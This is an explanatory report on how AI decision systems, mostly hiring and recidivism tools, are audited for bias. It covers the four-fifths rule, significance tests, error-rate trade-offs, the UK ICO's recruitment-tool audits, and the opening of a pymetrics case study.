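# Auditing AI systems for bias: methods, what auditors examine, and who does the auditing

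## What a bias audit is and how bias is measured

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system's data, workings or results disadvantage particular groups of people. The people in each group usually share a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability that discrimination law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Most audited systems help make decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a welfare payment, whom the police stop, or whether a court releases a defendant. The auditor may be a public authority, a consultancy, a university group or a newspaper, with access ranging from a spreadsheet of past decisions to the code itself.

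No settled standard specifies what a bias audit must include. Audit requirements are typically vague about which analyses to run, as the computer scientist Raghavan and the law professor Kim observe in their 2024 law review article, *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The result therefore depends heavily on which measure the auditor picks, and the common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

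### How unequal results arise

A typical system of this kind is a statistical model. Its developer collects records of past cases. Each record holds features, such as the contents of a résumé, and a label, the outcome to predict, such as whether the person was still in the job two years later. The developer then fits the model to predict the label from the features. Unequal results can come from the records, the labels, the features, or how the model is later used on new people.

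Records may contain too little data on some groups. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that hiring tools built on data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers can shut out qualified people by race, sex, ethnicity or disability. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem. If a model is right for 95% of a majority of 900 people and 70% of a minority of 100, its overall accuracy is still 92.5%.

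Labels can reflect past discrimination. If a firm that used to discriminate trains a model on its own past hiring decisions, the model learns whom that firm would have hired, which may differ a good deal from who would have done the job well. Performance reviews have the same weakness wherever managers undervalued one group. Label bias is hard to detect from the data alone, because a model that perfectly reproduces the biased labels is scored as perfectly accurate. Raghavan and Kim mention one partial check, which is to fit a separate model for each group. If the best models for two groups differ sharply, similar people may have received different labels. The check works mainly for simple linear models, and adapting it to others is still a research problem.

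Some inputs, such as names and postcodes, act as proxies for protected characteristics, so deleting race or sex from a model's inputs does not prevent it from using them indirectly. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), adds that outcome figures can fail to reveal the effect of proxies. A model may favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the totals are level while individuals still face different rules. Ferrara's test for this trains a second model to predict people's group from how much each input contributed to each of the first model's scores. If the second model predicts better than chance, the first treats the groups differently. An input that correlates with a protected characteristic may still be relevant to the decision. Ferrara gives the example of education, which may correlate with gender and also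 matter for the job. An auditor then has to judge whether using the input is justified.

Finally, a sound model can fail on people unlike those in its data. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a hiring model that selects groups at equal rates in New York City but not in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. They conclude that nobody can certify a model as fair in general, since a test result applies only to that model on that dataset.

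### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the two theories of discrimination in American employment law. Disparate treatment requires proof of intentional discrimination, while disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. Programming a résumé screener to deduct points from women is disparate treatment. If the screener deducts points for career breaks and rejects more women as a result, the issue is disparate impact. The markedly lower selection rate that results is also called adverse impact. Most bias audits look for impact because statistics can show it without evidence of intent.

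A statistical gap between groups is only the first step in a legal case. According to Raghavan and Kim, plaintiffs must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then argue that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Plaintiffs can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or method that serves the same purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Very few have won this way, but machine learning may improve their chances, because developers can often build several models of nearly equal accuracy whose gaps between groups vary widely.

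Correcting a disparate impact can itself raise a problem of disparate treatment. Many techniques for evening out selection rates feed each person's race or sex into the model. Legal scholars disagree about whether that is lawful, and the uncertainty has kept most developers of hiring tools from doing it. Some techniques use group membership only to choose between models, not to score applicants, but Raghavan and Kim report that these are not yet widely used.

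### Selection rates, the impact ratio and the z-test

The simplest measures need only a count of who applied, who got through, and which group each person belongs to.

- Selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ people in that group who applied.
- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a system screens 100 men and 100 women and selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. This system passes with a ratio of exactly 0.8, but it would have failed if it had selected one fewer woman, because the ratio would have been 0.78.

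That sensitivity to a single person points to what the ratio leaves out. Even a screener that took no notice of sex would seldom select exactly equal shares of men and women, so an auditor needs to know how easily chance could have produced the gap. The two-sample z-test is a common way to find out:

z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and r is the selection rate for all applicants combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if the system favored neither group. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in twenty.

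For the 100 men and 100 women, r is 0.45, the denominator is about 0.070, and z = 0.10 ÷ 0.070 = 1.42. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 16% of the time, so the result is not significant. If each group had 1,000 people and the selection rates stayed the same, the impact ratio would still be 0.80, but z would rise to 4.49, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide less than once in 100,000 times. Both systems pass the four-fifths rule, even though the gap in the larger one is almost certainly not due to chance alone.

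A small audit can miss large gaps. At selection rates like these, with 100 people in each group, a gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 1,000 in each group, a little over 4 points is enough. Detecting gaps is harder when auditors examine combinations of characteristics, such as women of one ethnic group over a certain age, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare. Ferrara's thesis presents a method that uses standard significance tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones. The method also calculates the smallest disparity that could be detected in a group of a given size. Readers need that figure to judge whether an audit that found no bias included enough people to detect it.

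### What is wrong with the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule began as an administrative convenience. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination, federal agencies developed differing guidelines on hiring tests. In 1978 four of them, including the EEOC, agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These required employers to validate a test only if it had an adverse impact. Validation meant showing by professional standards that the test measured what the job required. The agencies used the four-fifths rule as a rough threshold for deciding which tests had an adverse impact.

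Raghavan and Kim object to how software vendors, makers of fairness toolkits and academic researchers now cite the ratio as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. Some apply it to consumer finance, housing or criminal justice, although the agencies wrote it for hiring tests. Even in hiring, it was never a legal test. The agencies called it a rule of thumb and disclaimed its use in resolving individual complaints, and the US Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that it "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Judges have found for plaintiffs on other statistics when the ratio was above 0.8, and they have declined to infer discrimination from ratios below 0.8, particularly in small samples. They tend to rely on significance tests such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, which address the same question as the z-test.

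The second half of their argument is that the rule flags both too much and too little. Two firms each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. The rule condemns both equally, although the small firm would have shown a bias against men had it hired one more woman and one fewer man. (The z-test is more cautious than Raghavan and Kim are about the larger firm as well. Its z is 1.63, short of significance, against 0.52 for the small one.)

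Selective processes also fail the rule more easily than generous ones. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. One that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the second employer hires 170 fewer than it would at the white applicants' rate, while the first hires 5 fewer.

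Significance tests fix some of these problems, but with enough data they detect differences too small to matter. A significant result may therefore reflect the size of the employer more than how the system behaves. For this reason, courts consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance. Readers of an audit can't do the same if it reports a ratio without the head counts behind it.

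All these measures also assume a yes-or-no decision, but many systems produce a score or a ranking. A company can choose a cut-off score at which two groups pass at equal rates, even if one group fills the top of the list. If recruiters then call candidates from the top down, the auditor can learn very little from the equal pass rates about who gets hired.

The rule's official standing weakened during 2026. In June the Justice Department announced an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers into racial discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that the opinion doesn't change Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, and that private and state-law claims survive. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive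 rules in the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, published by the small British site TrustList, reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December 2026, but the vote still needs confirmation from a stronger source. Auditors can compute impact ratios with or without the EEOC's endorsement.

### Error rates, and why fair by one measure is unfair by another

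Selection rates take no account of whether the system was right. A model that picked applicants at random would pass every test described so far. To bring correctness in, an auditor needs the true outcome for each person and can then compare error rates. For a system that flags people as having some trait, such as being likely to reoffend, the main measures are these:

- False positive rate (FPR) = people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags ÷ all people without the trait.
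- False negative rate (FNR) = people with the trait whom the system misses ÷ all people with the trait.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV) = people whom the system rightly flags ÷ all people whom it flags.

Different measures of bias can give conflicting results for the same tool, as they did for COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica examined scores and later records from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. They compared false positive rates and found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, compared precision instead. It replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same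 share of high-risk Black and high-risk white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were bound to occur together. The proof needs one more quantity, the base rate p, which is the share of a group that has the trait. In a group of N people, Np have the trait, and the system correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. Precision fixes how many wrong flags accompany the right ones, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV for each. Dividing the wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people without the trait gives

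FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal.

Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, half the people will reoffend (p = 0.5). The system correctly flags 400 of those 500 and, at a precision of 0.8, wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the other group, a fifth will reoffend (p = 0.2). The system correctly flags 160 of those 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 5%. Among people who will not reoffend, those in the group with the higher base rate are four times as likely to be flagged, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

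An auditor could insist on equal error rates, but precision would then differ between groups with different base rates. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group. Precision stays at 80% where the base rate is 0.5, but where it is 0.2, the system now flags 160 of every 1,000 people correctly and another 160 wrongly, so its precision is 50%. A judge who knew this would have good reason to give a warning less weight for the group with the lower base rate.

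In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Critics had said that ProPublica set its threshold for "high risk" too low, at a score of 4, but Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance persisted at 7. When a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups, among people who will not reoffend, equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. For example, if the false positive rates are 20% and 5% and the label adds twelve months, non-reoffenders in the first group receive an average of 1.8 months more than those in the second.

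*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability. It considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that if the system gives people a 30% risk, about 30% of them in each group should turn out to have the trait. The other two are conditions of balance. People who have the trait should receive the same average score in every group, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

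A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of people in the group with the trait and y is the average score of those without it, then p = px + (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument holds however the scores were produced, so it applies to human judgment as much as to software. Similarly, a system can almost meet the three conditions only if it is almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal.

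The theorems do not establish which measure should give way, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. The base rates may also be inaccurate. Recidivism in these datasets usually means a new arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rate reflects that difference, and so does every error rate an auditor computes from the same data. Raghavan and Kim stress that the crude comparison of selection rates has an advantage here, because it does not use the labels and so biased labels cannot distort it.

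### Methods of auditing and who carries it out

Some of these measures can be computed only at certain times. A developer testing a hiring model before release can use past employees' outcomes to compute error rates and calibration for each group. Once the model is in use, nobody learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so auditors can't check its predictions about them. But the later audit uses data from real applicants, which avoids the risk that the test data don't resemble the people who actually apply.

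Auditors draw on five main methods, often in combination:

- Document review: the auditor reads design papers, policies, contracts and the records of earlier tests.
- Code and data inspection: the auditor examines the model, its inputs and its training data, looking among other things for proxies and thinly covered groups.
- Outcome statistics: the auditor calculates selection rates or error rates by group from the system's real decisions, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.
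- Benchmark tests: the auditor runs the system on a prepared set of cases with known answers and compares its accuracy across groups.
- Paired tests: the auditor changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outputs.

Which of them an auditor can use depends largely on the auditor's relation to the company. Leaving aside checks that a company runs on itself, there are four arrangements:

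- In a regulator-run audit, a public authority's own staff do the work, with the company's consent or by legal power.
- In a mandated private audit, a law obliges the company to buy an audit from an outside firm.
- In a voluntary third-party audit, the company lets outsiders in without any legal duty to do so.
- In an uninvited audit, researchers or journalists test the system without the company's cooperation. They often have only black-box access, which means that they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, the data or the model's internals.

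A company that supplies the data or helps set the terms of an audit can influence the result without falsifying anything. According to Raghavan and Kim, a firm worried about one group's selection rate can add well-qualified members of that group to the test data, or keep the dataset so small that no gap reaches statistical significance. If its tool searches a platform and recommends ten candidates to a recruiter, the firm can define the "applicants" as everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only those with the right qualifications, and each choice gives a different impact ratio. A regulator cannot easily prevent this with a common test set, because a model that scores video interviews must be tested on interviews and a model that scores questionnaires must be tested on questionnaires. Raghavan and Kim would at least make firms document and disclose such choices. They would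 also deny legal immunity to a firm that passes, since immunity would encourage it to choose data that produce a pass rather than data that best match its applicants.

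## The UK data regulator's audits of AI recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, used its own staff to audit companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. All the companies had agreed to take part. The ICO published the combined findings in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, called the findings "unprecedented insight" into information that companies usually guard.

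The ICO enforces data protection law, mainly the UK GDPR, but not the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination in hiring. Bias is part of its remit because the UK GDPR requires organisations to process personal information fairly. Its auditors therefore asked whether each company had taken adequate steps to find and correct bias, along with many questions about privacy.

### Scope and method

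The audits covered three kinds of tool. Sourcing tools search a database for people who fit a vacancy. Screening tools score written applications or predict a candidate's interest or likelihood of success. Selection tools score games, psychometric tests and interview answers, and some predict personality from a candidate's language and tone on video. The ICO left out biometric tools, such as those that detect emotion in video interviews, because it was preparing separate guidance on them. It also left out generative AI, so the findings don't extend to language models that screen résumés.

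The auditors examined the same ten areas at every company. Four relate directly to bias: the use of personal information to train and test AI; accuracy, fairness and bias mitigation; transparency; and human review. The other six were the privacy management framework, data minimisation and purpose limitation, trade-offs between privacy and other interests, impact assessments and risk management, information security, and relationships with third parties. The auditors read policies and procedures, interviewed compliance and technical staff, and reviewed evidence such as design documents, system specifications and management information.

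The ICO's account of its method gives no indication that the auditors ran their own statistical tests, submitted trial applications to a tool, or calculated selection rates from its records. The ICO's general guide to AI audits does allow for "potential data analysis" and tests of a company's controls, so the auditors may have looked at some figures. The guide also describes inspections of three to five days, with the company drawing up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors. The ICO cautions in the guide that such a short inspection cannot be conclusive.

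This kind of audit is better at showing what a company has failed to do than how its tool treats people. Auditors can establish from documents alone that a company has no bias test to show them, or that its privacy policy never mentions AI. But when a company provides a test that found no adverse impact, auditors who don't repeat the calculation are relying on the company's choice of data, groups and measure. The audits therefore did not establish whether any tool discriminated, and the ICO published no selection rates or error rates. Its report also doesn't give the number of companies audited, so readers can't convert "most" or "several" into a percentage.

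### Data representation

To assess data representation, an auditor checks whether the company knows the demographic make-up of its training and test data and has compared it with that of the people employers will use the tool on. The company should also test the model on people whose records were not in its training data.

Most providers had trained a single model on candidates' information from all their clients and supplied that same model to every client. They had generally kept training and test data apart, for instance in separate databases. Most knew that unbalanced data could cause bias, but ICO auditors found that not all had used sampling to make their datasets representative. Some had tried to remove demographic details and proxies instead, and others had accepted the risk and done nothing about it.

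One case study concerns a sourcing company that built a large database of profiles from job networking sites and data vendors. The company split the whole database at random into training, testing and validation sets, but the auditors could not tell how it kept the sets separate in practice.

Randomly splitting a database into training and test data gives each part roughly the same make-up as the whole. If women hold 40% of the jobs in a field but make up only 20% of the profiles in the database, they will make up about 20% of both the training and test data. The model then learns mostly from men's profiles, and the overall test result mostly reflects how well it performs on them.

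Testing a model on the same records used to train it causes a different error, because the model can partly memorise them. It may then score well on those records, including ones from a small group, but do badly on new people from that group. The ICO was concerned that accuracy or bias problems would stay hidden until after launch.

The ICO suggested k-fold cross-validation as a way to use less personal information. This technique divides the data into k equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until every part has been used once for testing. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes 50 from a minority. A single test set of 200 would contain about 10 of them, whereas five-fold cross-validation tests the model on all 50. This makes better use of a small group's records, but it can't correct a database that is missing most of that group.

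The ICO's example of good practice was a maker of game-based assessments. After the games, the company sent candidates an optional survey about their demographic characteristics and used the answers to make its training and test data representative. It also validated the tool on a third dataset, which contained the anonymised profiles of people who had not answered the survey.

The ICO also praised providers that gave each client its own model, trained only on that client's candidates, because this avoids pooling people's information. But the training data may be less representative, because a single employer has fewer past candidates than all the clients combined, and they may include hardly anyone from some groups.

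### Statistical accuracy

Providers had usually tested accuracy before launch, using a combination of metrics such as precision, recall and area under the curve. Recall is the share of suitable candidates the tool finds, or one minus the false negative rate. The area under the curve is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen suitable candidate higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

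Each provider tended to set its own accuracy target. Some used only inputs that correlated almost perfectly with the expected results, while others accepted a slight correlation because they considered the tool's output only indicative. Most providers repeated the tests at least periodically after launch, which matters because accuracy can decline as jobs and applicants change.

One provider had launched its tool without planning any test of accuracy, relying on it being "at least better than random". An area under the curve of 0.51 would meet that standard. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026), a legal commentary, describes the ICO as rejecting the standard outright, but the ICO was more lenient. It noted that the tool produced grades only in very limited areas and that hiring managers were told in training that the grades were indicative. Managers could also change a wrong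 grade, and the AI then learned from the correction. The ICO concluded that "better than random" would usually not be enough where AI makes recruitment decisions without human intervention. In those cases, it said, the company should set an accuracy target and meet it before processing anyone's information.

Good results on these metrics don't rule out label bias. One audited tool predicted whether a recruiter would move a candidate to the next stage, so its accuracy measured only its agreement with recruiters. A tool that learns from managers' corrections can also pick up their bias.

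Outsiders who run a tool can catch failures that its paperwork may not show. The campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms and published the results in July 2026 as *Humanless Resources*. It found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and that generic AI-written CVs outscored human-written ones even though they lacked obvious information. These reliability failures also complicate tests for bias, because a tester has to know how much the score varies for an identical CV before attributing a difference between two CVs to the applicant's name.

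### Bias testing and inferred characteristics

Providers usually tested for bias by comparing selection rates, and many used the four-fifths rule as their minimum threshold. When they found adverse impact, they could generally show the ICO what they had done about it, such as removing the input responsible or giving it less weight. Some makers of game-based assessments were the most thorough, measuring adverse impact for every input and demographic group before launch and repeating the measurements afterwards. After each recruitment campaign, their psychometrics specialists compared the distribution of scores in each group as well as the pass rates.

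Providers that did not measure adverse impact usually relied on removing demographic details and proxies for them from the inputs. Without a record of who belongs to which demographic group, a company can't tell whether this has worked.

Several providers had guessed the missing group labels for gender and ethnicity, often from a candidate's name and sometimes from other parts of the profile. The ICO objected that this restricted bias monitoring to gender, ethnicity and age, because the companies could not estimate the other characteristics that the Equality Act protects. Even for those three, the guesses worked only for broad categories, such as "white", "black" and "Asian". A tool could treat two groups within one category very differently without the test detecting it.

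The more basic problem is error in the labels. Labels that are correct for most people can still hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group apply for a job. The tool selects 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority, so the true impact ratio is 0.60. Suppose also that software guesses each person's group from their name and is right for 90% of people in both groups.

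- The software labels 180 people as minority: 90 correctly, and 90 who belong to the majority. The tool selected 27 of the first 90 and 45 of the second, which makes 72 of 180, or 40%.
- It labels 820 people as majority: 810 correctly, and 10 who belong to the minority. The tool selected 405 and 3 of them, which makes 408 of 820, or just under 50%.

The measured ratio is 0.80, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The effect is worse when the minority is smaller, because wrongly labelled members of the majority then make up more of the supposed minority group. The calculation also assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to how the tool scores people. If they are related, the measured ratio could be wrong in either direction.

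Providers generally could not show that their inferred data were accurate enough to reveal bias, and very few had properly assessed the risk that a test would miss it. The ICO concluded categorically that inferred data will not be adequate for this purpose and will not comply with the law. It published no error rates for the inferences, so its conclusion rests on the providers' lack of evidence that the data were accurate enough.

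Inferring candidates' ethnicity also raised legal problems. Ethnicity, like health, is special category data, which an organisation may process only if it has both a lawful basis and an additional legal condition. The ICO applies the same rule when a company deliberately infers such data. Some providers had not identified this additional condition, and candidates often did not know that providers had inferred this information about them.

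The sourcing company with the randomly divided database inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters filter people in or out of the suggested list on that basis. The ICO judged this unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis. The company had run no bias tests of its own and relied on an outside organisation, which had tested for adverse impact using only artificial data.

The ICO considers bias monitoring a legitimate purpose for collecting personal information. Under the data protection principle of data minimisation, an organisation should collect no more personal information than it needs, but the ICO says that what it needs depends on the purpose. A company that never asks about ethnicity holds less sensitive data, but it can't find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group. The ICO advised providers to ask candidates directly for demographic details, in an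 optional survey after the recruitment process. One provider it commended collected no more than ten years of job history for scoring and also asked candidates for demographic details, which it used only to monitor bias.

An optional survey leaves gaps, since candidates who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Another possible source is the equality monitoring data that employers collect on new staff. The ICO considers those records more accurate than guesses, but reusing them would probably breach the rule against processing information for an incompatible purpose. They also cover only people who were hired, and calculating a selection rate requires data on rejected candidates too.

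### Transparency

Candidates should be able to learn what information about them an AI tool uses, how it produces a score, and whether the company will use their data to train it. Employers need enough technical detail to explain this and to judge whether the tool suits their purpose.

Several of the privacy policies the ICO reviewed mentioned AI only in very broad terms, if at all. Some providers had a single policy covering several activities, groups of people or countries, which the ICO thought misleading in most cases. One company that scored written answers to interview questions referred candidates to the employers' policies for details, but those policies referred them back to the company's. The company also inferred candidates' characteristics from their names and used their anonymised applications to train its model, but told them very little about either practice.

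Another company, which collected profiles from public sites, had not contacted the people concerned. It relied on a legal exemption for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort, although it had everyone's name and email address. The ICO did not accept that the exemption applied and recommended that the company inform people within a month of obtaining their data.

The better companies published plain explanations, with graphics, of how their assessments worked and how they had trained and tested them. A technically complete explanation may be too hard for most candidates to follow. Providers also said that adding inputs to a model can make its output more accurate but harder to explain.

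Much of the confusion came from companies misjudging their legal role. Under the UK GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal information and bears most of the legal duties, while a processor acts on a controller's instructions. Some providers called themselves processors and tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to their clients, often through vague contracts. But an employer can't have controlled training that took place before it bought the tool, and the ICO considers a provider the controller for training a central model on data about several clients' candidates.

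Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law gives large developers too much freedom to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems but are often less able to find the risks.

### Human review

The audited tools were meant to support recruiters, who would make the decisions. Most providers also had staff who reviewed the AI's outputs or a sample of them. The ICO found that reviewers had training on what to check and how to record problems if their company had made this review a formal stage. At other companies, reviewers typically had no training and their checks were inconsistent.

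The sourcing company with the demographic filters did not review its search results. It relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions, but had not told them this or given them a way to do it. By contrast, some companies that graded written applications checked a random sample of grades, examined those that recruiters had changed, and tracked how many they changed. A low number of changes may mean that the grades are good, or that recruiters accept them without looking.

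### What the companies agreed to do

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations and partially accepted the rest. Each company received its own report, but the ICO published only a combined one, which names no company. When someone requested the advisory notes under freedom of information law, the ICO released them with identifying details redacted, according to the *IC-343033-J1V7 letter*. In *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment*, the software company Sapia.ai identified itself as a participant and said it had implemented all the recommendations specific to its platform. Unless a company discloses its own results, an employer choosing between products can't learn which of them had the serious faults.

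The ICO gave two different accounts of whether organisations carried out the recommendations they had accepted. In the audit report, it wrote that it had followed up with "certain organisations" where significant risks remained and had confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" implementing the recommendations. In the press release for the report, the ICO (2024) said that it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. The press release also quotes an audited company as "actively working to implement" its actions, which fits the audit report's more cautious account. Neither document contains before-and-after figures for bias in any tool.

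### Employers' use of automated hiring in 2025 and 2026

After auditing the suppliers, the ICO turned to their customers, gathering evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It published this evidence in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO described the exercise as "not an audit or investigation".

Its main finding was that many employers were probably making automated decisions without meaningful human involvement. This undermines an assumption behind the earlier audits, in which the ICO had tolerated the "better than random" tool because managers were there to correct its grades. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, efficiency and human involvement conflicted most noticeably when employers rejected candidates. One company received around 10,000 applications for 100 places and put everyone who met the basic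 requirements through an automated personality assessment.

Another employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates green, amber or red. In theory, a red rating did not rule anyone out, but the ICO reported in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red. If reviewers never did, the tool was in effect making the decision.

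The ICO wrote that many employers had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair, and that only a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Yet it also credited many employers with good practice because they reported asking developers about bias tests, running trials or monitoring results. Both could be true if employers often ask a supplier for reassurance but seldom check their own results thoroughly. Most of the tools now had an optional demographic question at the end of the process, as the ICO had recommended to providers in 2024. The ICO did not examine outcomes for candidates or fully explore how accurate the tools were.

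The ICO wrote to the employers that were probably making automated decisions and gave them a deadline to improve. Its *Next steps* records that 16 had already agreed to act on its recommendations.

Meanwhile, the law on solely automated decisions became more permissive. Employers could previously make significant decisions this way only with explicit consent, where a contract required it or where the law authorised it. According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), they can now rely on a wider range of grounds, potentially including legitimate interests, unless the decision uses special category data. They must still provide safeguards, and in the ICO's view candidates must be able to contest a decision in good time. An employer that wrongly believes a person is making the decision is unlikely to have those safeguards in place.

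### The power to compel an audit

The ICO carried out the recruitment audits under Section 129 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which allows it to assess an organisation's practice with that organisation's consent. It could instead have compelled companies to undergo audits by serving assessment notices under Section 146 of the same Act. A notice may require a company to admit ICO staff to its premises, hand over copies of documents, explain its equipment and let the staff watch it process personal data. A company can appeal, and it usually does not have to comply until the appeal is over, although the ICO can shorten the timetable in urgent cases. The law firm RPC notes in *ICO consults on revised data protection enforcement procedural guidance* that a company that disobeys a notice may face a financial penalty.

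The ICO seldom starts by compelling an organisation to undergo an audit. According to its *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, it can issue notices where it has identified high risks or where an organisation repeatedly fails to comply, and the cases usually come from its complaints or investigations teams. Companies that volunteer are more likely to explain their systems freely, but a company with something to hide can decline. Campaigners at Open Rights Group think the regulator is too lenient in general. In their *Reset the ICO* campaign, they point out that in 2024 it took "regulatory action" in one case out of 25,582 complaints.

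The regulator's powers grew in February 2026. Under an assessment notice, auditors can interview only willing staff, but the regulator can now use an interview notice to compel a person to attend and answer questions. It can also use an assessment notice to require a company to commission and pay for a report from an approved person on a matter the regulator specifies. The law firm Kingsley Napley likens this to the "skilled person reviews" that Britain's financial regulator orders. The Information Commission took over these powers when it replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, a change of governance that the culture department, DCMS, announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

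The ICO can set terms for how an approved person's report is prepared and what it contains, so it could presumably require selection and error rates by group, calculated from a tool's real decisions, which the recruitment audits lacked. The company would pay for the report, as in a mandated private audit, but would have less room to choose the data and the measure. Whether the ICO will use this power on hiring tools is uncertain, as it has said only that it will use its new powers "where necessary for the most serious cases".

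## pymetrics: a voluntary audit and a later study of real outcomes

The American company pymetrics sells employers a screening tool based on online games. It let outsiders see far more than the companies in the ICO's published audits did. In 2020 it paid university researchers to inspect its code, and it later gave a second team its scores for about 4.2 million real job applications. The first team found that pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact in the way it claimed. The second team found adverse impact in dozens of the jobs it had screened applicants for.

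### How pymetrics scored applicants and tested its models

Applicants played twelve core games, adapted from psychology experiments, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The software turned each person's play into a set of numerical features. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe three groups of players whose data pymetrics used to build a model for a client:

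- The in group consisted of the client's own high performers in the role, typically 50 to 100 people.
- The out group was a sample from pymetrics' database, chosen to resemble the people likely to apply.
- The bias group was a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had volunteered their race and gender. It had equal proportions of each group.

The model learned to tell the in group from the out group, so a high score meant that an applicant played the games like the client's best current employees. A data scientist ran the model on the bias group and calculated the impact ratio for the demographic group with the lowest pass rate. The software searched for the combination of features that predicted best with the least bias. Pymetrics says it released a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If no model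 passed, its staff went back to the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples.

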